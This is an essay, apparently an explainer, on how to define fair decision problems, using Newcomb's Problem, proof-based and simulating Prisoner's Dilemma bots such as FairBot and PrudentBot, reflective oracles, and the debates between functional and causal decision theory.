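Newcomb's Problem counts as fair because Omega, the other player, fills box B with a probability that depends only on how likely the agent is to take just that box. Adding 1% noise changes how Omega responds to that likelihood, but its response still depends on nothing else about the agent. The version in which Omega rewards conscious endorsement is unfair, because predicted actions don't determine what a player endorses.

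PrudentBot's only outsider is DefectBot. DefectBot uses no predictions, so it is fair, and so is PrudentBot. MetaBlueEyedBot's outsider is BlueEyedBot, which should count as unfair because it treats the blue-eyed and brown-eyed CooperateBots differently. If BlueEyedBot is unfair, so is MetaBlueEyedBot.

### Prejudice in the predictions

These verdicts assume that P is a sensible estimate, but the definitions don't require this. orthonormal calls this part "grossly underspecified" and admits that you could write BlueEyedBot into the estimator.

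For example, suppose an agent cooperates if it thinks its opponent is at least 90% likely to cooperate. Its estimator assigns a 95% chance of cooperating to programs that contain the comment "blue eyes" and 5% to all others. The agent's move depends only on its subjective probabilities, so it counts as fair. Yet the blue-eyed CooperateBot gets 2 from it and the brown-eyed one gets 0, as they do from BlueEyedBot.

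Requiring the estimates to match actual frequencies would not guarantee fairness. Suppose 95 of 100 blue-eyed programs and 50 of 100 brown-eyed programs always cooperate, while the rest always defect. An estimator that uses only eye colour could match these frequencies by giving every blue-eyed program a 95% chance of cooperating and every brown-eyed program a 50% chance. The agent would cooperate with every blue-eyed program and no brown-eyed one, so the 50 brown-eyed cooperators would earn 0, while the five blue-eyed defectors would earn 3.

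A stricter rule would require the estimate to be right for each program separately. That protects both CooperateBots, but not FairBot. If the agent expects the brown-eyed FairBot to defect, the agent defects, so FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects. If the agent expects the blue-eyed FairBot to cooperate, the agent provably cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too. Both predictions come true, even though the agent based them on eye colour.

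Proof search closes this loophole if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. An agent that acts on what PA proves can't choose predictions to suit its prejudices, because PA's axioms determine what is provable. Adding a comment to CooperateBot's source code doesn't affect the proof that it cooperates. PA also proves, by Löb's theorem, that two FairBots cooperate with each other whatever their eye colour, so neither can settle on a self-fulfilling prediction of defection.

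The proof search must also be the same for every opponent. An agent could search for proofs of up to a million lines about blue-eyed opponents but only up to ten lines about brown-eyed ones. It would never prove anything false, but it would miss many brown-eyed cooperators. Modal combat prevents this by putting no limit on the length of proofs about any opponent.

### More than one accurate prediction

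orthonormal chose mixed strategies in the hope that every set of agents would have a unique fixed point, meaning one set of probabilities that fits all their rules. Probabilities do rescue some matches that otherwise have no result. Suppose CopyBot now cooperates with the probability that it expects its opponent to cooperate, and ContraryBot with the probability that it expects its opponent to defect. If x and y are the two players' probabilities of cooperating, their rules give these equations:

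| Match | Equations | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| CopyBot against ContraryBot | x = y, y = 1 − x | Both cooperate half the time |
| CopyBot against CopyBot | x = y, y = x | Any probability from 0 to 1, the same for both |

The first match had no solution when each player had to choose a definite move. The second had two and now has infinitely many.

orthonormal's hope rests on an analogy with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced to let programs predict each other without endless simulation. An oracle here is an imaginary device that a program can consult. You give it a program and a number p, and ask whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than p. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

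That freedom avoids a version of the liar paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and both answers are allowed.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that can answer such questions about every program with access to it. They also show that agents who use such an oracle to choose the action with the best causal consequences will play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game comes from some reflective oracle. For example, a game in which two drivers must choose the same side of the road has three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or both choose at random. Different oracles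 produce different equilibria, so the analogy supports the claim that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also gives all players access to the same reflective oracle. It objects to simply assuming a Nash equilibrium because it isn't clear why players would learn to play any particular equilibrium.

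The choice between fixed points can be prejudiced, although Fallenstein and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose two programs each query a reflective oracle about whether the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate, and each cooperates if the answer is yes and defects if it is no. The oracle can consistently answer yes to both programs or no to both. It could answer yes for blue-eyed pairs and no for brown-eyed pairs, even though neither program's rule refers to eye colour.

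Because a rule can have multiple solutions, even BlueEyedBot can satisfy the definition of a fair agent, a gap orthonormal doesn't list. A fair agent may use predictions about all the players, including itself, so its rule could be "cooperate with the probability that I expect myself to cooperate". BlueEyedBot follows this rule if it predicts itself accurately, but so does every other agent, because the equation is just x = x. Forbidding self-prediction wouldn't be enough, since BlueEyedBot could predict an outsider that copies BlueEyedBot's expected move. Requiring an agent's rule to have only one solution would be a better repair. In modal logic, the corresponding rule, A ↔ □A, has cooperation as its only solution.

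### What an agent does by default

orthonormal also suspects that each fair environment may need a default action. An agent has to return a strategy for every possible environment, but infinitely many environments may have actions with no common names or order. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption in mathematics, guarantees that you can pick one action from each, but it doesn't supply a rule for doing so. A labelled default would.

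But labelling one action the default can change the result of a game. On AXRP, Oesterheld considers programs that output A if they can prove that the other program outputs A, and otherwise output B. Two such programs both output A, whether A stands for cooperation or defection. So if proof-based agents take the default action when they find no proof, FairBots will cooperate when defection is the default and defect when cooperation is the default. Two environments with identical payoffs could then have opposite outcomes, and a fair environment would no longer be just a function from actions to payoffs.

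### Two bots that test each other

The definition of a fair agent refers to other fair agents, so it needs a starting point. orthonormal suggests requiring outsiders to have a lower rank than the agent that consults them, where an agent's rank is the largest number of environments it can reason about when making any decision. orthonormal worries that this would exclude some interesting, well-defined agents.

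Counting environments is stricter than modal combat's method of counting layers of consulted agents. Suppose a bot checks how its opponent treats it and ten very simple programs. The bot reasons about 11 environments, so an agent that makes only two predictions couldn't consult it. In modal combat, an agent would need to be only one rank above the bot to consult it.

Even counting layers excludes agents that consult each other. Consider a new pair, LeftBot and RightBot. Each cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with both of them:

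Left(X) = C ↔ □[X(Left) = C] ∧ □[X(Right) = C]

Right(X) = C ↔ □[X(Right) = C] ∧ □[X(Left) = C]

LeftBot and RightBot can each contain the other's code by a standard programming trick. Every input is inside a box, so their matches with each other and with modal agents have unique results. Against modal agents, both act like FairBot. This is because PA proves that LeftBot and RightBot always make the same move, so a modal agent must treat them alike and the two conditions are equivalent.

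Are they fair? Both use only predictions, so the answer depends on whether the outsider that each consults is fair. The definition allows two answers:

- To find the smallest class of fair agents, start with the agents that consult no outsiders, then repeatedly add those whose outsiders are already in the class. LeftBot can't enter before RightBot, and RightBot can't enter before LeftBot, so both stay out.
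- To find the largest class, start with all agents. Remove those that use anything other than predictions, then repeatedly remove those that consult an outsider no longer in the class. Neither bot gives you a reason to remove the other, so both stay in.

Both classes satisfy orthonormal's definition, so it doesn't settle whether the pair is fair. The smallest class seems safer, but it would exclude any group of agents that each check how a newcomer treats the other members. Admitting LeftBot and RightBot causes no harm if they predict by proof, since Löb's theorem makes both bots cooperate with FairBots of either eye colour. If the two bots used estimates instead, they could expect cooperation only from blue-eyed FairBots and be right every time.

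### BlueEyedBot joins the game

orthonormal is unsure whether requiring outsiders to be fair prevents the MetaBlueEyedBot problem in general. The requirement does stop an agent from consulting BlueEyedBot when BlueEyedBot isn't playing, but it doesn't apply to agents in the game.

A three-player example, also new here, shows what this exemption allows. Each player chooses a move towards each of the other two, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the two Prisoner's Dilemmas. ReferenceBot cooperates with a player only if it expects that player to cooperate with both it and the third player. It never considers agents outside the game, so it belongs even to the smallest class of fair agents.

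Now let the players be ReferenceBot, BlueEyedBot and a FairBot, with proofs settling the predictions. ReferenceBot treats FairBot exactly as MetaBlueEyedBot would:

| FairBot's eyes | From BlueEyedBot | From ReferenceBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Brown | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When FairBot is the designated player, the problem is unfair, as it should be, because BlueEyedBot is one of the other players. But when BlueEyedBot is the designated player, the others are FairBot and ReferenceBot, so the same game among the same programs is fair.

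That makes sense if fairness concerns only how the others treat the designated player. But it means you can't judge whether a game is fair by looking at ReferenceBot alone. ReferenceBot makes the brown-eyed FairBot lose a point only because BlueEyedBot is present. If the third player were fair and predictions were reliable, ReferenceBot would treat both FairBots alike.

### Choosing between predictions

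Garrabrant's *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* proposes a way to choose among several accurate sets of predictions. Each player receives one prediction, written as a string of Cs and Ds. The first letter is the opponent's predicted move, the second is what the opponent predicts the player will do, and so on. Each player must also have a response to an empty string, although the chance of receiving one is zero.

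To work out a match, you choose a player at random to go first and give it the empty string. Its move becomes part of the other player's prediction, the other player's move becomes part of the next prediction, and so on forever. Each player's probability of cooperating is the long-run frequency with which it cooperates.

ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if the string is empty and otherwise copies the first letter. When it plays itself, the first move is C, and every later move copies the first, so it is also C. If the response to an empty string were D, both players would always defect. Predictions of constant cooperation and constant defection are both accurate, and the response to an empty string, which almost never occurs, determines whether the players cooperate or defect. Since each program has one fixed response for all opponents, eye colour doesn't affect the choice.

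ProbabilisticPrudentBot cooperates with itself and with ProbabilisticFairBot, exploits CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a higher probability than its opponent does. If it goes first against CooperateBot, the moves are DCCCDCDCDC…, so it defects from its third turn onwards. Against itself, the moves are DDCCCC….

This program doesn't use predictions about DefectBot or any other third party. One of its rules is to defect when the string starts with CDC, meaning the opponent will cooperate despite predicting defection. In modal combat, no rank-0 agent can both get FairBot to cooperate and defect against CooperateBot. Garrabrant's predictions include the information that those agents lack, which suggests that PrudentBot needs its third-party test partly because of the limits of proof. orthonormal's formula allows probabilities of outcomes but not information about what the players predict,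 so it would have to be broader to cover this program.

Garrabrant calls the proposal "very hand-waivey" and leaves much of the mathematics open, including how to extend it to other games. A commenter pointed out that some matches are impossible to compute. For example, HaltingBot cooperates if a given program halts in fewer steps than the length of its prediction string. Its long-run behaviour therefore depends on whether that program ever halts, which no general method can determine.

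The commenter also objected that real agents would have to generate their own predictions and guard against an opponent that acts like ProbabilisticFairBot on finite strings but defects on infinite ones. The commenter thought guarding against this would require using Löbian reasoning to prove that the opponent follows the framework, in which case the agents might as well use such reasoning to cooperate directly.

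### Running the opponent's program

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot makes its own predictions by simulation. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the process is certain to stop, after about 1/ε levels on average.

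With x and y as the two probabilities of cooperating, the equations are x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x. The only solution is that both always cooperate, so the small chance of unconditional cooperation gives the pair a unique fixed point, which two CopyBots lack. However, the program also cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε against it on average, so cooperating remains the best response as long as ε is at most 1/2.

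*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this simulator and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it proves that the simulator will, and the simulator is certain to cooperate if FairBot does. So if there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate.

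PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulator doesn't always defect against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.9, for example, they cooperate and both earn 2. If θ is 0.95 instead, PrudentBot always defects and the simulator cooperates 10% of the time, so PrudentBot averages 1.2 and the simulator 0.9.

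A simulator could run PrudentBot's third-party test too, although Oesterheld doesn't propose this. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability 0.1. Otherwise, it first runs its opponent once against DefectBot, and defects if the opponent cooperates. If the opponent passes, it copies the opponent's simulated move against itself. Each copy has a 10% chance of failing this test, so the probability that two copies cooperate satisfies

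x = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × x.

The solution is only about 53%. The program would do much better if it ran the DefectBot test 100 times and rejected only opponents that cooperated in more than half the runs. It would then almost always cooperate with its copies and still defect against CooperateBot 90% of the time. So a third-party test doesn't require proofs, but it has to tolerate some error if it relies on random simulations.

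### A definition for simulators

The 2024 paper *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* offers a simple formal model for a single agent, in which other parties are "dependants" whose policies are functions of the agent's policy. Because these functions take only the agent's policy as input, the model can represent a Newcomb predictor but not a prejudice about eye colour. However, the policy covers only the agent's actions in the present problem, so the model has no obvious place for PrudentBot's test of how its opponent would play against an absent DefectBot.

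Cooper and colleagues come closer to defining a fair agent. They call a program *simulationist* if it uses the other players' programs only by running them against programs that are either in the game or simulationist themselves. This definition has the same structure as orthonormal's, including the exemption for players. DefectBot is simulationist, so a simulationist program may run opponents against it.

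To explain why they restrict third parties, Cooper and colleagues describe a program that works much like MetaBlueEyedBot. It runs its opponent against a third program that inspects the opponent's text. An ε-grounded FairBot opponent usually copies the third program's move, so its move reveals something about its text to the first program, which never read that text. They also describe a three-player case in which one program uses the second player's simulated move to check whether the third player's text exactly matches a stored copy.

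Cooper and colleagues' definition fills two of the gaps in orthonormal's. Predictions come from running the opponent's actual code, so a programmer can't simply write a prejudice into an estimator. The definition is also explicitly inductive, so it picks out the smallest class that meets its conditions and excludes two programs that would qualify only by consulting each other. But it doesn't cover the proof-based FairBot and PrudentBot, which analyse their opponents' code instead of running it. It also doesn't guarantee that simulations end, so Cooper and colleagues have to add conditions about halting.

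Limiting players to simulationist programs can also make cooperation harder. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case all three get 9. Programs that compare text can sustain full cooperation, but simulationist programs with separate sources of randomness can't, because a pirate who defects only occasionally may escape punishment when the other two don't both detect it. Simulationist programs can sustain full cooperation if they share a source of random numbers.

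## Is the line between fair and unfair problems worth drawing?

Decision theorists want a definition of fairness because they compare theories by how much each theory's followers earn, and a low score is evidence of a bad choice only if the problem isn't biased against the agent. Nobody needs such a definition just to play in a tournament.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use fairness in this way in *Functional Decision Theory*. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, quotes their central claim from a version that he refereed for a journal. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed there that functional decision theory (FDT) does at least as well as its main rivals in every dilemma that passes the paper's informal test of fairness, under which the outcome may depend only on behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The value of this claim depends on whether the test draws the line between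 fair and unfair dilemmas in the right place, and a causal decision theorist would draw it elsewhere.

### Why predicted decisions may count

A causal decision theorist can object that even Newcomb's Problem is unfair. On this view, we make decisions so that we can act on them and bring about good effects. A Predictor that responds to your decision before you act adds a side effect unrelated to this purpose, like someone who pays people to believe that the sky is green.

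Yudkowsky answers with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Your car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and you promise the only other driver a reward for taking you home. You can't lie convincingly, so if you would break the promise once you were safe, the driver can tell and leaves you there. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 and the reward is $100. A completely selfish driver would rescue only people who will pay, even with no wish to reward irrationality. Anyone who can predict other people even slightly has reason to treat them according to those predictions, so making the outcome depend on your decision isn't an arbitrary addition to the problem.

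PrudentBot is like the driver. It defects against CooperateBot because that earns 3 instead of 2. MetaBlueEyedBot, by contrast, loses points because of its prejudice. It earns 1 against a brown-eyed FairBot, when cooperating would have earned it 2. But self-interest can't be what makes an agent fair. TrollBot is fair under orthonormal's rule even though its preferences lose it points, and a landlord may make money by being prejudiced. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to let predicted decisions count, but it doesn't explain why an agent may base its choice on a dilemma involving DefectBot but not on one involving BlueEyedBot.

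Real drivers can't read people perfectly, but Yudkowsky replies that even a tiny ability to predict is enough to make causal decision theory miscalculate. Suppose Newcomb's Predictor is right 50.01% of the time. Taking only box B is then worth $500,100 on average, and taking both boxes $500,900. Taking both is still better by $800, but a causal agent would calculate an advantage of $1,000. Once the Predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, taking only box B is better. If you were choosing an amount of money instead of one of two actions, even the $200 error could change your choice.

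Causal agents can behave well to protect their reputations, but this motive can fail when they know which round is the last, so a new theory may still be needed. Yudkowsky imagines five rounds of Newcomb's Problem, with everyone knowing that the fifth is the last. A causal agent has no reputation to protect in the fifth round, so it takes both boxes. The Predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty whatever happened earlier. The agent therefore has nothing to gain by taking only box B in the fourth round, and the same reasoning applies to every round before it.

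Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria, who always makes the decision with the best payoff, given how outcomes depend on decisions. If outcomes depend only on decisions and Gloria knows the rules, no other agent can do better on average. Causal agents do as well as Gloria on a narrower class of problems, where outcomes depend only on the physical act.

Parfit's desert problem isn't strictly in Gloria's class, because a human driver responds to more than the decision. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely but wrongly believe that they will pay. Yudkowsky calls such problems "decision-contaminated". His best real-life example is therefore unfair by his own test, though it shows that predicted decisions matter outside philosophy. He sees no use in objecting that real life is unfair. He claims only that a causal agent who expected such problems would want to decide as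 Gloria does, not that he has proved causal decision theory irrational.

### Outthinking the predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Things go wrong for a clever agent as follows:

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns what it predicted.
2. The agent now treats the contents of box B as settled, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.
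3. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it can work out in general terms that the agent will reason like this. It leaves box B empty.

The agent gets $1,000, while a one-line program that always takes only box B gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can predict what the program will do.

Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether a version of Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor is reliable only for algorithms below a certain complexity. In the ordinary version, the prediction depends only on what you choose. In this one, two agents could both take only box B and the more complicated one could find it empty. PrudentBot has a similar limitation, since it defects against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1.

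The replies to Leong disagreed. The user cousin_it had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problem: single-player games that unfold move by move, programs that can consult an oracle about which programs halt, and formulas of provability logic. Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't fit any of them, and cousin_it knew of no suitable class made up of ordinary programs. jessicata imagined a long series of these problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. It would eventually learn any consistent policy, whatever the agent's source code, so the agent's results would depend only on its policy. This is a good argument that the series is fair in the long run, but it doesn't apply to a complicated agent that plays only once.

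orthonormal's candidate definition would count even the single game as fair, although orthonormal doesn't discuss it. The definition lets a player act on its own probability estimates and doesn't require them to be good, so a weak predictor still qualifies as a fair agent.

Wei Dai suggested a different standard, that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. Dai thought Agent Simulates Predictor met this standard because it resembles a kind of bargaining. Suppose a human and a powerful updateless agent play a version of the symmetrical ultimatum game, with $10 to share. The human knows only that the agent predicts well, and asks for $9. The agent foresees this and asks for $1, so the better predictor earns less. Dai found this unsatisfactory, while Leong thought such results were sometimes just part of dealing with other agents.

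By Dai's standard, a dilemma against BlueEyedBot would also be fair, because real people discriminate by appearance. The standard is useful for identifying problems that deserve study, but losing in a problem that meets it isn't necessarily evidence of a bad choice.

Dai also questioned whether anyone needs a fair class at all, since theorists could instead look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems agents will actually face. Leong suspected that doing well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor means doing badly on others. Dai replied that if a different theory does well on each kind of problem, an agent could work out which kind it faces and apply the right theory.

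That combination is hard to build. The extra reasoning needed to identify the problem could make the agent too complicated for the weak predictor, which is the difficulty the combination was supposed to solve. If the combined theory can be written as a modal decision theory, Fallenstein's theorem implies that it also has an "evil" problem of its own.

Leong defended idealised classes as a source of ideas, since thinking about one class of fair problems led to causal decision theory and thinking about another led to timeless decision theory. Modal combat is another example. It assumes unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real program has, but that assumption made it possible to prove that rank-0 agents can't match PrudentBot. Dai's proposal is still the better guide for choosing an agent to deploy, because that choice depends on which opponents are common. The proposal would apply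 wherever orthonormal drew the line, so it is not a specific objection to letting agents base cooperation on predicted behaviour in other dilemmas.

### Preparing for unfair problems

The commenter who thought orthonormal was trying to define unfair as evil also objected on the basis of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a policy in advance for every observation it might make, giving more weight to the situations it cares about more. These weights can come from the Solomonoff prior, which favours worlds that a short computer program could generate. The weights don't change when a philosopher announces that the agent is in a fair thought experiment, so the commenter saw no reason for the agent to prepare specially for fair problems.

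This is right about what an agent should prepare for. For example, whether a brown-eyed FairBot should cooperate with BlueEyedBot depends on how often it expects to meet BlueEyedBot and MetaBlueEyedBot, not on whether either dilemma is fair.

But fairness matters to someone comparing agents' scores afterwards. If a blue-eyed FairBot beats a brown-eyed one, that doesn't mean the blue-eyed program reasons better. The updateless objection shows that agents don't need the distinction, whichever definition you use, but it doesn't count against using the distinction to compare agents.

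### Yielding to a rock but not to a robot

A dispute over *ldt and everything else can be irrational* raises a problem closer to orthonormal's rule. In its ultimatum game, a follower of logical decision theory (LDT) names $1 against a natural rock marked "$9", but not against a robot built to demand $9.

The post, by King, uses the game to prove that no agent does best on every problem. Take any agent X:

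- If X always names $1 against the rock, consider the game against X. The rock gets $9, but X can average at most $5 against its own copy.
- If X sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, consider the game against the rock. X averages less than $1, while an agent that always names $1 gets $1.

One commenter set the LDT game aside as unfair, and King replied that LDT agents then aren't fair agents. The commenter still maintained that LDT is probably best on fair problems, which King compared to calling a hare the best racer in a race that only tortoises may enter. It is awkward to call LDT the best theory for fair problems if a game against an LDT agent isn't one of them.

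King added that the proof still works if you admit only fair agents, as long as games against them count as fair problems, which they do under orthonormal's definition. The rock is fair because it applies the same condition to everyone. So no fair agent can do best on every fair problem, much as every agent in modal combat has some opponent that favours a rival. Drawing orthonormal's line therefore can't give us a theory that always wins, but it can still rule out some bad explanations of why an agent lost.

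Commenters also pointed out that an LDT agent could treat rocks and robots alike, accepting any demand for $9 with a probability just under 5/9. A robot making that demand would then earn slightly less than $5 on average, so nobody would gain by building one. But the agent would average only about 55 cents against a natural rock, when it could have had $1. To collect the full dollar without encouraging people to build robots, it has to treat rocks and robots differently even though both demand $9.

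If King's reply excludes the LDT agent simply because payoffs against it depend on the opponent's algorithm, it should exclude PrudentBot too. Another commenter put the source-code Prisoner's Dilemma outside LDT's fair class because FairBot defects against opponents that are too hard to predict. PrudentBot also defects against such opponents, including the FairBot that uses PA+1.

orthonormal's rule gives a better reason to keep PrudentBot. PrudentBot applies the same two tests to every opponent, and both concern the opponent's moves. The rock and the robot would demand $9 from anyone, so no third-party test could tell them apart. The selective LDT agent has to know where its opponent came from. It could try to predict whether the builder would have made the robot if LDT agents always refused such demands, but a natural rock has no builder, so it would still need to know which of the two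 it was facing. King's reply therefore works against the LDT agent in the post, but not against PrudentBot under orthonormal's rule. The rule does allow PrudentBot to penalise agents for being hard to predict, which a stricter definition would forbid.

### Does earning more make a choice rational?

All of these comparisons use agents' earnings as evidence of how rationally they choose. Schwarz rejects this. Suppose you have a secret that would ruin you if it got out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts who will pay very well, though not infallibly, and you are certain never to face anything similar again. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from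 neutral premises.

He also points out that "earning more" can mean two things. In a version of Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes, you can see whether the million is there before you choose. Suppose a predictor that is right 99% of the time plays with 1,000 people who always leave the $1,000 behind and 1,000 who always take both boxes. On average, the results would be:

| | Million present | Million absent | Average |
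|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among people who see the same thing, those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more, but over the whole population they get $979,000 less on average. Schwarz thinks it is better to compare agents across a wide range of problems, regardless of how they came to face them. He admits he can't prove this to someone who prefers the population average.

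Each side can interpret the fairness condition to suit itself. Causal decision theorists can say that Newcomb's Problem is unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. If "depends" refers to evidence instead, the test often favours evidential decision theory, under which you choose the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. Schwarz concludes that the test favours FDT only on a reading made to fit FDT. This is a serious problem for using fairness to decide between theories, since people who disagree about what is rational will also disagree about which problems to include.

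Yudkowsky had answered a similar argument in 2010, when he argued that if you reject a new theory whenever its decisions look absurd under your present one, you can never change your mind. This is a reasonable reply to Schwarz's reaction to the blackmail case, but it doesn't show which of the two ways of measuring success is right.

Schwarz also suggests getting the benefits of cooperation by changing what agents care about. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, you and your twin each serve one year if you both keep quiet and five if you both confess. If only one of you confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose you care about your twin's years in prison as much as your own. If your twin keeps quiet, keeping quiet yourself reduces the total from ten years to two, and if your twin confesses, the total is ten either way. A causal agent with these preferences would keep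 quiet. But these preferences, like kindness towards CooperateBot, change the payoffs so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Schwarz's objection is weaker against fairness between programs. You submit a program before its opponents read it, so your choice of program causes them to cooperate or defect. In a tournament with only the four reference programs, even a causal decision theorist would enter PrudentBot. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count such effects, at least when they come from how the agent is disposed to make decisions.

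PrudentBot responds to that kind of disposition when it checks how you would treat DefectBot. MetaBlueEyedBot is harder to classify as fair or unfair, because a FairBot's disposition to cooperate with BlueEyedBot depends partly on eye colour.
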